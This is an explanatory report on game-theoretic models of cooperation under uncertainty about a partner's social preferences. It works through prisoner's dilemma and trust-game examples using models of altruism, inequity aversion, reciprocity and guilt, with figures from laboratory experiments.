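# How agents should act when they are unsure of other agents' preferences

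## What does it mean to be unsure of another agent's preferences?

Agents often have to decide whether to cooperate with someone whose motives they cannot see. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats this as a problem of incomplete information, in which each player knows its own preferences but has only beliefs about the other's. The preferences that matter most for cooperation are social preferences, the part of what an agent values that depends on how others fare or have behaved. In the same situation, it can be worth cooperating with a partner who repays favours but not with one who cares only for itself, and the two may look alike from the outside.

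Suppose two strangers, Ana and Ben, sit at separate screens in a laboratory. They cannot talk and will never meet again. Each chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice, and each then collects a sum in euros:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | Ana 15, Ben 15 | Ana 0, Ben 25 |
| **Ana defects** | Ana 25, Ben 0 | Ana 10, Ben 10 |

The experiments in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future* (Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi, 2025) used these amounts, which form a prisoner's dilemma. If Ben cooperates, Ana earns 25 euros by defecting and 15 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she earns 10 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting earns her 10 euros more in either case, and Ben can reason the same way about her. So both defect and earn 10 euros each, although they would have earned 15 each if both had cooperated.

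### Payoffs and preferences

That argument assumes that Ana and Ben care only about how many euros they each get for themselves. The euros are material payoffs, which are what players receive, leaving aside any concern for others. A player's utility reflects everything the player values, so it can differ from the material payoff. Weibull, in *Testing game theory*, complains that experimenters carefully specify the "game protocol" (roughly, who may do what and what each then receives) but usually just hypothesise the players' preferences, although a game is not fully defined without them. By that standard, the table above is only a protocol, and which game Ana and Ben are playing depends on what they care about.

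Suppose Ana would feel so guilty about taking 25 euros from someone who had cooperated with her that the money would be worth only 10 to her. She values every other outcome at its amount in euros. Cooperating is then worth 15 to her if Ben cooperates and 0 if he doesn't, while defecting is worth 10 either way. She would rather cooperate with a cooperator than defect on one, which is how Kölle and colleagues define a prosocial player. A dislike of unequal outcomes can produce the same preference, as can a wish to return kindness or to follow a norm.

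If Ben has the same preferences, and both of them know it, the dilemma is gone. What remains is a coordination game with two Nash equilibria, pairs of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. In one both cooperate and get 15. In the other both defect and get 10. Both players prefer the first, but nothing guarantees that they will reach it, because Ana does best to cooperate only if she expects Ben to. Knowing that Ben is prosocial tells her that he would like to match her cooperation. It doesn't tell her that he expects any. (A few people, 4% of the participants in the experiments of Kölle and colleagues, would cooperate even with a defector. Between two of them, mutual defection is no equilibrium at all.)

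Unselfish players can face prisoner's dilemmas too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, people who rationally pursue any goals whatever may all achieve less than if they had not pursued them individually. Two charity directors devoted to different causes, for example, could be in Ana and Ben's position. The dilemma disappears when a player cares specifically about how they treat this partner.

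### What Ana may not know about Ben

Ana may not know what Ben wants for himself, how much he cares about others, what he believes about her, or what strategy he follows. These are separate unknowns, though how much he cares about others affects the other three.

In a laboratory, what Ben wants for himself is the least of Ana's uncertainties about his preferences. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, remarks that when outcomes are sums of money, one can usually assume that each player prefers more money for himself and that everyone knows this. The main open question is then how much risk he would take to get it. Outside the laboratory there is more to be unsure of, since a business partner may want market share or prestige. Social preferences also make it harder to infer what Ben wants for himself. When he gives up 10 euros by cooperating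 with a cooperator, Ana can't tell from that alone whether he cares about her or has little use for 10 euros.

In the simultaneous game, Ben's beliefs about Ana matter only if he has social preferences of some kind, because a selfish Ben defects whatever he thinks of her. A conditional cooperator cooperates when he expects or sees the other player cooperate and otherwise defects, so if Ben is one, his choice depends on what he expects Ana to do. People's beliefs also vary with their own preferences. Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners’ dilemma*, asked 96 students in Zürich how likely another participant was to answer cooperation with cooperation. Conditional cooperators put the chance at 67% on average and students who defected whatever the other player did put it at 35%, while the true rate was 47%.

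A strategy is a plan for what to do in each situation that may arise, and it depends on both preferences and beliefs. A conditional cooperator who expects others to defect will defect, just as a selfish player would. An observer who sees Ben defect once therefore can't tell whether he is selfish or pessimistic. The difference is important because reassuring him that others will cooperate would change his behaviour only if he is pessimistic.

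### Types and priors

Reasoning about a partner's preferences can lead to an infinite regress. Ana's choice depends on what she thinks Ben's preferences are, on what she thinks Ben thinks hers are, and on what she thinks he thinks she thinks about his. Harsanyi blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory of games with incomplete information, and he found a way around it.

His device is an imaginary lottery, held before play begins, that assigns each player a type. A type covers all of a player's private characteristics, including its preferences and what it knows or believes about the others. Each player sees only its own type, but everyone knows the odds. Ana's uncertainty about Ben becomes uncertainty about the result of a draw, like not knowing which cards he holds, so the standard methods of game theory apply. One can also picture the players as drawn at random from a population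 with a given share of each type. Harsanyi's example was two firms competing on price, neither of which knows the other's costs or how much the other knows about its rival's costs. The device also handles uncertainty about which actions are available. If Ana doesn't know whether Ben can take some action, the modeller can turn her ignorance of his options into ignorance of his payoffs by assuming he can take it, but allowing for the possibility that its payoff to him is so low that he never would.

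Ana's prior is the set of probabilities she gives to Ben's possible types before she sees him act. A Bayesian equilibrium assigns an action to every type of every player so that no type could expect to do better by acting differently, given the prior and what the other types do.

The game with guilt shows how much the prior can matter. Suppose some players are selfish and the rest are prosocial in the way described above, and the prior probability of a prosocial partner is 44%, the share that Kölle and colleagues found. Selfish types defect. If every prosocial type cooperated, a prosocial Ana who cooperated would get 15 with probability 0.44 and otherwise nothing, an expected utility of 6.6, while defecting would give her a sure 10. She therefore defects, and so does every other prosocial player by the same reasoning, so the only equilibrium is one in which everybody defects. If the prior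 is 80%, cooperating is worth 12 to her, and there is also an equilibrium in which the prosocial types cooperate. At 44%, two prosocial strangers who meet will defect and get 10 euros each, although they could have had 15 each if they had known each other's types.

All this assumes that the players' beliefs derive from one distribution that they all know. Harsanyi called such beliefs consistent, and he later extended the theory to cases where they are not. The gap between 67% and 35% among the Zürich students seems inconsistent with this assumption, and Miettinen and colleagues attribute much of it to a consensus bias, the tendency to assume that others act as oneself does. But the gap could also be reasonable. Someone with no idea how common cooperators are might treat every possible share as equally likely and then count herself as the single case observed. She should then expect two-thirds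 of the others to cooperate if she is a cooperator and one-third if she is a defector, which is very close to the students' averages. The match may be luck, though, since the same reasoning fails for their other forecast. Both groups would themselves defect on a defector, so each should have expected about a third of the others to cooperate with one, but their actual estimates were 12% and 21%.

### Learning from a move

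In the simultaneous game, Ana must choose before seeing what Ben does. The sequential prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs, but one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. A selfish second mover defects whether the first mover cooperates or defects, and a first mover who is sure the other player is selfish will defect too.

Suppose Ben moves second, after Ana has cooperated. He can have 15 euros and leave her 15, or have 25 and leave her nothing. Ana has already moved, so Ben doesn't need to predict what she will do, and his choice is unusually clear evidence of his preferences. Experimenters use this by having each participant choose both a first move and a response to each possible first move by the other player. They then assign the roles at random and carry out the choices that apply.

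First moves are muddier evidence. A thoroughly selfish player may open with cooperation in the hope of meeting a partner who reciprocates. In the Zürich experiment 33 of the 36 conditional cooperators cooperated as first movers (92%), and so did 13 of the 45 unconditional defectors (29%). A first move still carries information, and Bayes' rule fixes how much:

P(type | move) = P(move | type) × P(type) / P(move)

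The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of a type after the move. If Ana meets one of the 81 students who remain after excluding 15 of two rarer types, her prior that he is a conditional cooperator is 36 in 81, or 44%. She then learns that he cooperated as a first mover against somebody else. Of the 46 students who did so, 33 were conditional cooperators, so her posterior is 72%. If he had defected, her posterior would be 9%, because only 3 of the 35 students who defected were conditional cooperators.

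Such a posterior may not carry over well to another game. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, had people play eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs and found that more than 70% of them changed their second-mover strategy at least once. They were more likely to reciprocate cooperation when defecting would gain them little and hurt the first mover a lot. "Conditional cooperator" therefore describes a person in a particular game. The underlying weight a person puts on others' payoffs is a better candidate for a type that holds across games. Ana should hesitate to apply her 72% to a game where the temptation to defect is twice as large.

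In the trust game, players choose an amount rather than one of two actions. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) introduced it in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* and designed it to exclude reputation, binding contracts and threats of punishment as reasons to behave well. EconPort's *Investment Game* describes a common version, in which an investor and a trustee start with 10 dollars each. The investor sends the trustee any part of her 10 dollars, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee returns as much as he likes. If she sends everything, he has 40 dollars and she has none. If he then returns more than 10 but less than 30 dollars, both end up with more than they started with. A selfish trustee returns nothing, and an investor who foresees this sends nothing. Yet 55 of the 60 investors in the original experiment sent something.

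A transfer in this game has more than one possible motive. An investor may send money because she trusts the trustee to repay it, or because she is happy for him to have it. He may return some because she was kind to him, or because he dislikes ending up so far ahead of her. The investor can at least choose how much to risk, for example by sending only 2 dollars, while Ana's two options don't give her that choice.

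### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose Ana moves first in the sequential version of the running game. If she cooperates and Ben is selfish, he exploits her, and she gets nothing, 10 euros less than if she had defected. If she defects and Ben is a conditional cooperator, she gets 10 euros, 5 less than if she had cooperated. The second mistake is also harder to detect. Ana knows when she has been exploited, but if she defects first, a selfish partner and a conditional cooperator both defect in reply, so she never finds out whether she missed a chance to cooperate. An over-suspicious agent therefore gets little correction from experience.

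To make the trade-off concrete, suppose Ana meets each of the 81 Zürich students once, at the running game's payoffs, and they behave as they did in their own game. That assumption about their behaviour is generous, given what Baader and colleagues found.

| Ana's rule | Times exploited | Chances missed | Euros lost to errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | 45 | 0 | 450 |
| Cooperate only with those who cooperated as first movers | 13 | 3 | 145 |
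| Cooperate with no one | 0 | 36 | 180 |

If Ana follows the middle rule and decides that she is too harsh, she can start cooperating with everyone, which recovers 3 missed chances but exposes her to 32 more exploiters. If she decides that she is too soft and stops cooperating, she escapes 13 exploiters but gives up 33 willing partners. With her information fixed, she can reduce one error only by committing more of the other. Better information lowers both. If she had known nothing about the students and tossed a coin for each, she could have expected about 22 exploitations and 18 missed chances, compared with 13 and 3 under the middle rule.

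The last column counts only Ana's euros. When a selfish Ben exploits her, she loses 10 euros but he gains 15, so together they have 25, compared with 20 under mutual defection. If Ana valued Ben's money as much as her own, she would not consider this an error. How much weight she should give to exploitation relative to a missed chance depends on her own social preferences as well as her guess about Ben's.

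## How are social preferences, trust and reciprocity modelled?

The simplest way to model a social preference is to put a fixed weight, w, on the partner's payoff:

utility = own payoff + w × partner's payoff

A selfish player has a weight of 0. A player who values the partner's euros as much as her own has a weight of 1, and a spiteful player, who would pay to make the partner poorer, has a negative weight. In the running game, if Ben cooperates, cooperating too costs Ana 10 euros and gives him 15 more, so she cooperates if her weight is above 10/15, or two thirds. If Ben defects, cooperating still costs her 10 euros and gives him 15 more (25 instead of 10), so the threshold is the same.

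A fixed weight therefore cannot make Ana a conditional cooperator in this game. She cooperates whatever Ben does or defects whatever he does, so she doesn't need to guess anything about him. Yet 36 of the 96 Zürich students were conditional cooperators. To account for such people, economists let the weight vary, depending on the model, with who is ahead, what sort of person the partner is, what the partner intended or what the partner expected.

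### Measuring the weight

Psychologists call this weight social value orientation and often write it as an angle, θ. The player maximises own payoff × cos θ + partner's payoff × sin θ, so the weight is tan θ. The angle is 0° for a selfish player, 45° for a player who cares equally about both payoffs, and 33.7° at the two-thirds threshold. The angle is the player's type, so a partner who doesn't know it has to estimate only one number.

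Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, estimate it with six questions. In each one, a person picks a point on a line between two ways of paying themselves and a stranger, for example anywhere from 100 for themselves and 50 for the stranger to 50 and 100. Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019) describe the questions as generalised dictator games: one player decides, the other has no say, and the rate at which money converts between them differs from question to question. The score is

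angle = arctan((average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50))

Scores from 22.45° to 57.15° count as "prosocial". This range starts well below 33.7°, so the term is used more loosely here than in the rest of this report.

The scores are stable, with a correlation of 0.915 between people's angles when they answered again a week later and their original angles. But they predict cooperation only weakly. Among 100 people who took the test and then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the correlation between angle and cooperation was 0.239, so the angle accounted for only about 6% of the variation in choices. Differences in what people expected of their partners probably explain some of the rest. The test is also coarse. Someone with a fixed weight anywhere between 0 and 0.41 would score 7.8° on the six questions, and someone with any weight from 0.43 to 1 would score 37.1°. People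 with weights of 0.5 and 0.9 would therefore get the same score, even though the first would defect in the running game and the second would cooperate.

### Being ahead and being behind

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them at least as much when they are behind as when they are ahead. For two players the formula is

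utility = own payoff − α × (amount by which one is behind) − β × (amount by which one is ahead)

Here β lies between 0 and 1 and is never larger than α. A player with a β of 0.5 who is ahead doesn't mind whether she keeps a dollar or hands it to her partner. A player with an α of 4 who is behind would pay a dollar to take 1.25 dollars away from her partner.

Suppose Ana has cooperated and Ben now chooses. Defecting would put him 25 euros ahead, which is worth 25 − 25β to him, while cooperating is worth 15, so he cooperates if β is above 0.4. This matches the earlier two-thirds threshold, because a β of 0.4 puts a weight of 0.4 on her payoff and 0.6 on his own. If Ana has defected, Ben defects whatever his α and β, since cooperating would cost him money and leave him behind. The model therefore produces conditional cooperators. Ben's type is the pair α and β, but if Ana moves first, she only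 has to guess whether his β exceeds 0.4. If they move at the same time, his α matters too, because the more he dislikes being behind, the more confident he must be that Ana will cooperate before he does so himself.

Not everybody minds being behind. Charness and Rabin (2000), in *Social Preferences*, use a more general formula that leaves the question open:

utility = own payoff + ρ × (partner's payoff − own payoff) when ahead
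utility = own payoff + σ × (partner's payoff − own payoff) when behind

Inequity aversion is the case where ρ is positive and σ is negative. If both are negative, the player is competitive and wants to outdo the partner. If both are positive, with ρ larger, the player wants to raise everyone's payoff, especially the lowest. In the running game, a player cooperates with a cooperator if ρ is above 0.4, and with a defector if σ is above 0.4. Kölle and colleagues found a few people willing to cooperate even with a defector. They would need a σ above 0.4, which inequity aversion rules out.

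These formulas represent trust as Ana's belief about Ben's type, not as a separate term. When she moves first, how strong that belief must be for her to cooperate depends on her own type. If she is selfish, she cooperates only if she puts the chance of his repaying her above 67%. If she has a fixed weight of 0.29 on his payoff, 47% is enough, because she gets some satisfaction from his 25 euros even when he exploits her. If she is inequity averse with an α of 0.6, she needs 83%. Someone who sees her cooperate therefore can't tell from that alone how much she trusts him.

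### Caring about what the partner is like

In the models so far, if Ana learns that Ben is spiteful, she changes her forecast of what he will do but not how much she wants him to have. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, lets her belief about his type enter her utility directly. Each player has a private coefficient of altruism, a, between −1 and 1, and puts this weight on the partner's payoff:

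weight = (own a + λ × partner's a) / (1 + λ)

The number λ is between 0 and 1 and is the same for every player. If it is 0, the formula reduces to a fixed weight, which Levine calls pure altruism. If it is positive, players are kinder to partners they believe to be kind. A player who doesn't know the partner's a uses its expected value, given the population and the partner's moves so far. Moves therefore also act as signals, because a generous move makes the partner think better of the mover and treat her better. Levine's players care whether their opponents are "nice people", so he doesn't have to define a fair outcome for every game.

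He estimated the numbers from two experiments. The first was the ultimatum game, in which a proposer demands part of 10 dollars and a responder accepts the rest or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount. Levine took the last of ten rounds from experiments that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, and sorted the 130 demands into three groups:

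| Demand | Share of demands | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| About $5 | 28% | 100% |
| About $6 | 52% | 82% |
| About $7 | 20% | 65% |

He then assumed three types, each making one of the demands. Altruists ask for 5 dollars, "normal" players for 6 and spiteful players for 7, so the share of each demand is also the share of that type. Responders must come from the same population. About a fifth of them reject a demand for 6 dollars, and these would be the spiteful ones. A demand for 7 dollars is accepted by 65% of responders, made up of all the altruists and most of the normal players. Because only some normal players accept, they must be indifferent between accepting and rejecting. Accepting gives them 3 dollars and gives 7 to a proposer whose demand has shown him to be spiteful, so they must put a weight of −3/7, or −0.43, on his money.

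Pure altruism, in which λ is 0, cannot explain both the rejections and the demands. Normal players would put a weight of −0.43 on everyone else's money, even when making demands themselves. A demand for 6 dollars would then be worth 0.80 × (6 − 0.43 × 4), or 3.43, to them, and a demand for 7 would be worth 0.65 × (7 − 0.43 × 3), or 3.71. They would therefore demand 7, but they actually demand 6. The spite needed to explain their rejections is too strong to explain such modest demands. A positive λ can explain both, because it allows normal players to be mildly spiteful in general and much harsher towards someone who has made a greedy demand. The data allow any λ between about 0.22 and 0.58. Levine chose 0.45, with coefficients of −0.9 for spiteful players and −0.22 for normal ones, and admitted that the choice within the range was somewhat arbitrary.

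The ultimatum data fit any value of the altruists' coefficient from 0.1 to 0.9, so Levine estimated it from a centipede game, in which two players take turns either to grab 80% of a pot or to pass, which doubles it. At the last move, a player can take 3.20 dollars and leave the partner 0.80, or pass and get 1.60 while the partner gets 6.40. Levine infers that the partner has shown himself to be an altruist by then, so the weight an altruist puts on his payoff equals the altruists' coefficient. About 18% of players passed, fewer than the 28% who are altruists, so altruists must be indifferent between grabbing and passing. Passing lowers their own payoff by 1.60 dollars and raises the partner's by 5.60, so their coefficient must be 1.60/5.60, or about 0.29.

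The model was then tested on the earlier moves of the centipede game, with no parameters left to adjust. Its average error, measured as the money players lost by not making the choices that were best for them under the model, was about 1.5 cents per player per game, compared with about 14.5 cents for a model in which everyone is selfish.

The resulting population is 20% spiteful (−0.9), 52% normal (−0.22) and 28% altruistic (0.29), with an average of −0.21. If Ana is one of the altruists, her weight on Ben's payoff depends on what she knows about him:

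| What Ana knows about Ben | Calculation | Her weight on his payoff |
|---|---|---|
| He is an altruist | (0.29 + 0.45 × 0.29) / 1.45 | 0.29 |
| Nothing | (0.29 + 0.45 × −0.21) / 1.45 | 0.13 |
| He is spiteful | (0.29 + 0.45 × −0.9) / 1.45 | −0.08 |

She would pay a euro to give a known altruist 4 euros, but she would pay it for a stranger only if the stranger gained about 8. She would pay a little to keep money away from Ben if she knew he was spiteful. Only her information about the other person differs between these cases.

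None of these weights is close to two thirds. In the running game, the fitted model predicts that nobody will cooperate, not even an altruist who has just seen another altruist cooperate. But Kölle and colleagues found that, at exactly these stakes, 44% of people would rather cooperate with a cooperator than defect.

Part of the trouble is that generosity costs more in the running game than in the centipede game. Giving Ben a euro costs 67 cents, while giving the partner a dollar at the last move of the centipede game costs 29 cents. The 18% who passed showed that they would pay the lower price, but not how many of them would pay more. Levine assumed that all altruists are alike and exactly indifferent about passing, so he treated the minimum they would pay as an estimate of the most they would pay.

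But that can't be the whole explanation. Levine also looked at an experiment by Isaac and Walker in which people could contribute to a common pool. In its four versions, giving the others a dollar cost about 78, 26, 11 and 4 cents, and last-round contributions were 0%, 7%, 29% and 24% of the maximum. The 7% suggests that some people are more altruistic than the model allows. But nobody paid 78 cents, so these data are no evidence that 44% would pay 67 cents. The settings also differ because Levine deliberately used last rounds, after players had gained experience, and the pool had at least four contributors.

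A distribution fitted to one game is therefore a reasonable prior for games with similar prices and similar players, but a poor one elsewhere. An agent that took Levine's numbers as certain would never cooperate in the running game. The model allows coefficients up to 1, so its form can still be used, but the numbers need re-estimating. Even the form fits ordinary dictator games poorly, as Levine concedes. Giving away a dollar in those games costs a dollar, so players with coefficients below 1 should give nothing, yet people do give.

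### Rewarding good intentions

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, has players respond to what the partner meant to do. He first measures how kind Ana is to Ben:

kindness = (payoff she gives him − equitable payoff) / (highest payoff she could give him − lowest)

The equitable payoff lies halfway between the most and the least she could give him without wasting money, that is, leaving out choices that make one of them worse off and neither better off. Each of these amounts depends on what she thinks Ben will do. Ben can't see what she thinks, so to judge her kindness he needs a second-order belief, a belief about her belief. His utility is

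own payoff + perceived kindness of partner × (1 + own kindness)

If Ben seems kind, Ana gains by being kind to him, and if he seems unkind, she gains by hurting him.

Suppose both players expect cooperation. Ana can give Ben 15 euros or nothing, so the equitable payoff is 7.5, and her kindness is 0.5 if she cooperates and −0.5 if she defects. Ben's kindness to her is also 0.5. Cooperating then adds 0.75 to her utility and defecting adds 0.25, but she would gain 10 euros by defecting. Rabin doesn't fix how many euros a unit of utility is worth. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if 10 euros count for less than half a unit, so it stops being one when the stakes are high enough. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at any stakes, because each player then sees the other as unkind and is happy to hurt them.

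Rabin's players all have the same formula and know it, so there are no types to guess, only beliefs. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, give each player a sensitivity to kindness, Y, which can serve as a type:

utility = own payoff + Y × own kindness × perceived kindness of partner

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger measure kindness in money, as the payoff given minus the equitable payoff, and have players reassess each other's kindness after every move. Rabin's model ignores the order of moves, which allows an odd equilibrium in the sequential prisoner's dilemma. The second mover plans to cooperate even after a defection, but the first mover cooperates, so the plan is never tested. If players must respond sensibly to every possible move, the second mover defects after a defection.

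Suppose Ana has moved first and cooperated. If she expected Ben to defect, she thought she was giving him 25 euros rather than the 10 he would have had if she had defected. Her kindness is the amount by which 25 exceeds the midpoint of those two payoffs, 17.5, so it is 7.5. If she was sure he would cooperate, she thought she was giving him 15 rather than 10, and her kindness is only 2.5. A favour therefore looks smaller if the giver expected to profit from it. Ben's weight on Ana's payoff is her perceived kindness multiplied by Y, and he cooperates only if that weight exceeds two thirds. If his Y is above 0.27, he cooperates whatever he thinks she expected, and if it is below 0.09, he always defects. With a Y of 0.15, he cooperates only if he thinks she put the chance of his cooperating below 61%.

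On Rabin's own measure, the discount is complete. If Ana is sure that Ben will match her move, defecting would leave each of them with 10 instead of 15. The measure excludes that option from the comparison as wasteful. Cooperating is then her only efficient choice, so it shows no kindness, and Ben has no reason to repay it.

Ana now has to guess both Ben's Y and what he thinks she expects of him. Sohn and Wu (2021), in *Reciprocity with Uncertainty About Others*, make Y private information and find that this can either raise or lower cooperation, depending on the game. The theory has some experimental support. *Sequential reciprocity in two-player, two-stage games* reports an experiment in which players stated their first- and second-order beliefs in a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a small ultimatum game. About 80% of first movers did what was best for them either materially or according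 to the theory, and nearly all the others were kinder than it predicts. The 80% includes players whose choices self-interest alone would explain, so it is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems.

Models can also combine motives. In *A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006), players respond to both the outcome and the intention behind it. *Pay It Forward* (Chuan and Zhang, 2025) combines altruism, inequity aversion and indirect reciprocity to explain why people who receive a gift give to someone else. In its experiment, altruism and indirect reciprocity encouraged such giving and inequity aversion discouraged it.

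### Not wanting to disappoint

Ben may also cooperate because he would feel guilty about letting Ana down. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Guilt in Games*, define letting someone down as leaving them with less than they expected before play began. In a two-player game where only one player's choice can disappoint the other, that player's utility is

own payoff − g × (payoff the partner expected − payoff the partner got)

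The second term is zero if the partner got at least what she expected. The guilt sensitivity, g, is the type.

If Ana cooperates first and thinks Ben will cooperate with probability q, she expects 15q euros. If he defects, she gets nothing, so he has let her down by 15q. He therefore cooperates if g × q is above two thirds. With a g of 1, he needs to think that she put the chance of his cooperating above two thirds. If he knows that she is selfish, he can infer from her move that she thought the chance was at least that high.

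Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni (2015), in *Incomplete Information Models of Guilt Aversion in the Trust Game*, point out that strangers in a laboratory can hardly know each other's sensitivity to guilt. They therefore treat this sensitivity as private information, and let players with the same sensitivity hold different beliefs about their partners. Ana then has to guess both how sensitive Ben is to guilt and how much he thinks she is counting on him.

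Battigalli and Dufwenberg distinguish this simple guilt from guilt over being blamed. In one of their examples, Ann and Bob can each steal 2 dollars from Cleo, who sees only whether her money is gone. If g is between 1 and 2, simple guilt can keep both of them honest, but guilt over being blamed can't, because Cleo wouldn't know which of them to suspect. An agent whose partner feels guilty only over being blamed should therefore consider what the agent itself will be able to observe.

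The evidence for guilt is hard to interpret. In several experiments, people who thought their partner expected more also gave more. But Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007) note that generous people may assume that others expect generosity, the same consensus bias that may have affected the Zürich students' forecasts. In an experiment in *Guilt and Fairness* (Stringhi, 2026), making the players' endowments more unequal cut the proportion of trustees willing to share from 44% to 20%. Their average estimate of what the other player expected also fell, from 0.35 to 0.20. Guilt would produce this pattern, but so would inequality if it lowered sharing and expectations separately.

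### Telling the models apart

All these models can explain why Ben would return Ana's cooperation, so seeing him do it doesn't show which model is right. They differ in what they predict would change his willingness to cooperate. The table shows how it would differ from the ordinary case, in which Ana is a stranger who chose to cooperate. Each column changes one thing about that case, and only the last changes Ana's expectations.

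| Ben's motive | A computer made Ana's move | Ana is known to be generous to others | Ana was sure he would repay her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | No change | No change | No change |
| Levine's altruism | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's reciprocity | None left | No change | Lower |
| Guilt aversion | No change | No change | Higher |

If Ben is inequity-averse, he considers only the payoffs he can choose between. In Levine's model, he also considers what kind of person Ana is, and her move is evidence of that only if she chose it. The evidence is weaker if she was sure of being repaid, since a selfish person would then have cooperated too. If Ben is reciprocal, he has no reason to repay a move that Ana didn't choose, however generous she may be to others. The last column distinguishes reciprocity from guilt, provided an experimenter changes Ben's beliefs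 about Ana's expectations instead of just asking him what they are.

Levine estimated that a fifth of people are spiteful by nature. He proposed testing this by checking whether at least a fifth would deprive a stranger of money at little cost to themselves, even if the stranger had done nothing. Charness and Rabin ran an experiment in which player B could either take 200 units and give player A 800, or leave both with nothing. When A had made no prior move, none of 36 B players chose to leave both with nothing, a result with a probability of about 1 in 3,000 if Levine's estimates were right. When A had turned down an even split to put B in this position, 6 of 58 did. The spite that Levine found in ultimatum games therefore looks more like retaliation than a fixed trait.

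Another of their comparisons is evidence against models based only on outcomes. B could choose 400 units for each player, or take 375 and let A have 750. When A had made no prior move, about 50% of people in B's role made the small sacrifice, whereas Levine's estimates would have predicted 28%. Inequity aversion can't explain this choice, since it left B with half as much as A. When A had first turned down 550 for each player, only about 10% made the sacrifice. B's options had the same payoffs in both cases, so a B who cared only about payoffs would have chosen the same way each time.

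Models of reciprocity predict that drop, but they also predict that responders will reward kindness, which they didn't do here. When A had given up a chance to take 800 and leave B with nothing, 38% of responders made the sacrifice, fewer than when A had done nothing at all. Responders in these experiments chose before they knew whether A's move would make their choice count, which may have weakened both gratitude and anger. But if the pattern holds for Ben, Ana can't expect her cooperation to make him willing to help her if he wasn't already, while defecting first could make him unwilling if he was.

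## When should an agent cooperate with a stranger it meets once?

If Ana and Ben meet only once, he can't reward or punish her later, so her choice depends only on what she values and on the probability p she assigns to his cooperating. Suppose they move at the same time and Ana is inequity averse, where α measures how much she dislikes being behind and β how much she dislikes being ahead.

If she cooperates, she gets 15 with probability p. Otherwise she gets nothing and ends up 25 behind, which is worth −25α to her. If she defects, she gets 25 − 25β with probability p and 10 otherwise. So she cooperates if

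15p − 25α(1 − p) ≥ (25 − 25β)p + 10(1 − p)

which rearranges to

p ≥ (10 + 25α) / (25α + 25β)

This applies if β is above 0.4. Below that, the threshold exceeds 1, so no belief about Ben would make Ana cooperate. If α is 0, the threshold is two thirds at a β of 0.6 and one half at a β of 0.8. The guilty Ana who valued 25 ill-gotten euros at only 10 has a β of 0.6.

The more she dislikes being behind, the more cautious she is. Raising α adds the same amount to the top and bottom of the fraction, which moves it towards 1. At a β of 0.8, the threshold rises from 50% when α is 0 to 75% when α is 0.8 and 92% when α is 4. Within the limits that Fehr and Schmidt set on α and β, the threshold is always above 70%. Inequity aversion is therefore a much better explanation of why people repay cooperation than of why they would cooperate without knowing what the other person will do.

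### How two people in a hundred can end cooperation

Ana can't treat p as a fixed fact about Ben, because he is making the same calculation about her. Suppose α is 0 for everyone and the population contains three types. The last two columns show two versions of this population, which differ only in that 2% of people have moved from the middle group to the selfish one.

| β | Chance of cooperation needed | Share, first version | Share, second version |
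|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| 0.6 | 66.7% | 22% | 20% |
| 0 (selfish) | Never cooperates | 33% | 35% |

In the first version, 67% of people can cooperate. If all of them do, cooperating is worth 0.67 × 15 = 10.05 to the middle group, just above the 10 they get from defecting. In the second version, at most 65% could cooperate, so cooperating would be worth only 9.75 to the middle group, and they defect. That leaves only the 45% of people with a β of 0.8, who need a 50% chance that the other person cooperates, so they defect too. Mutual cooperation falls from 45% of meetings (0.67 × 0.67) to none.

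Most of the people who stop cooperating would have continued at 65%, but they stop because the middle group stops. If the group with a β of 0.8 had made up 51% of the population, they would have gone on cooperating and the collapse would have stopped there. An agent therefore needs to know both how many people would repay cooperation and how much reassurance each type needs. The share who would repay it is only an upper limit on p, and the reassurance each type needs determines how far p falls below that limit. Even in the first version, cooperation isn't guaranteed, because if everyone expects defection, everyone defects.

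### Letting one player go first

If Ben moves second, only his β matters, because he doesn't have to guess what the other player will do. *Cooperation and Signaling with Uncertain Social Preferences* (Duffy and Muñoz-García, 2013) shows that when players know each other's preferences, cooperation in the simultaneous game requires both players to be sufficiently averse to being ahead, while the sequential game requires this only of the second mover. If 44% of players are prosocial, as Kölle and colleagues found, 19% of random pairs could cooperate in the simultaneous game and 44% in the sequential one.

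If Ana moves first and doesn't know Ben's type, she needs to know only what share of second movers repay cooperation. If she is selfish, two thirds is enough, since a two-thirds chance of 15 euros is worth 10 on average, the same as she would get by defecting. In the first population above, every first mover would cooperate, including the selfish ones, and 67% of meetings would end in mutual cooperation instead of 45%. The equilibrium in which everyone defects also disappears.

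The actual 44% is well below two thirds, yet 37% of participants in Kölle and colleagues' experiments cooperated when moving first. Some may have been too optimistic. Others may have cared enough about their partner to take the risk. Given how second movers responded, placing a fixed weight of about 0.4 on the partner's payoff would justify it.

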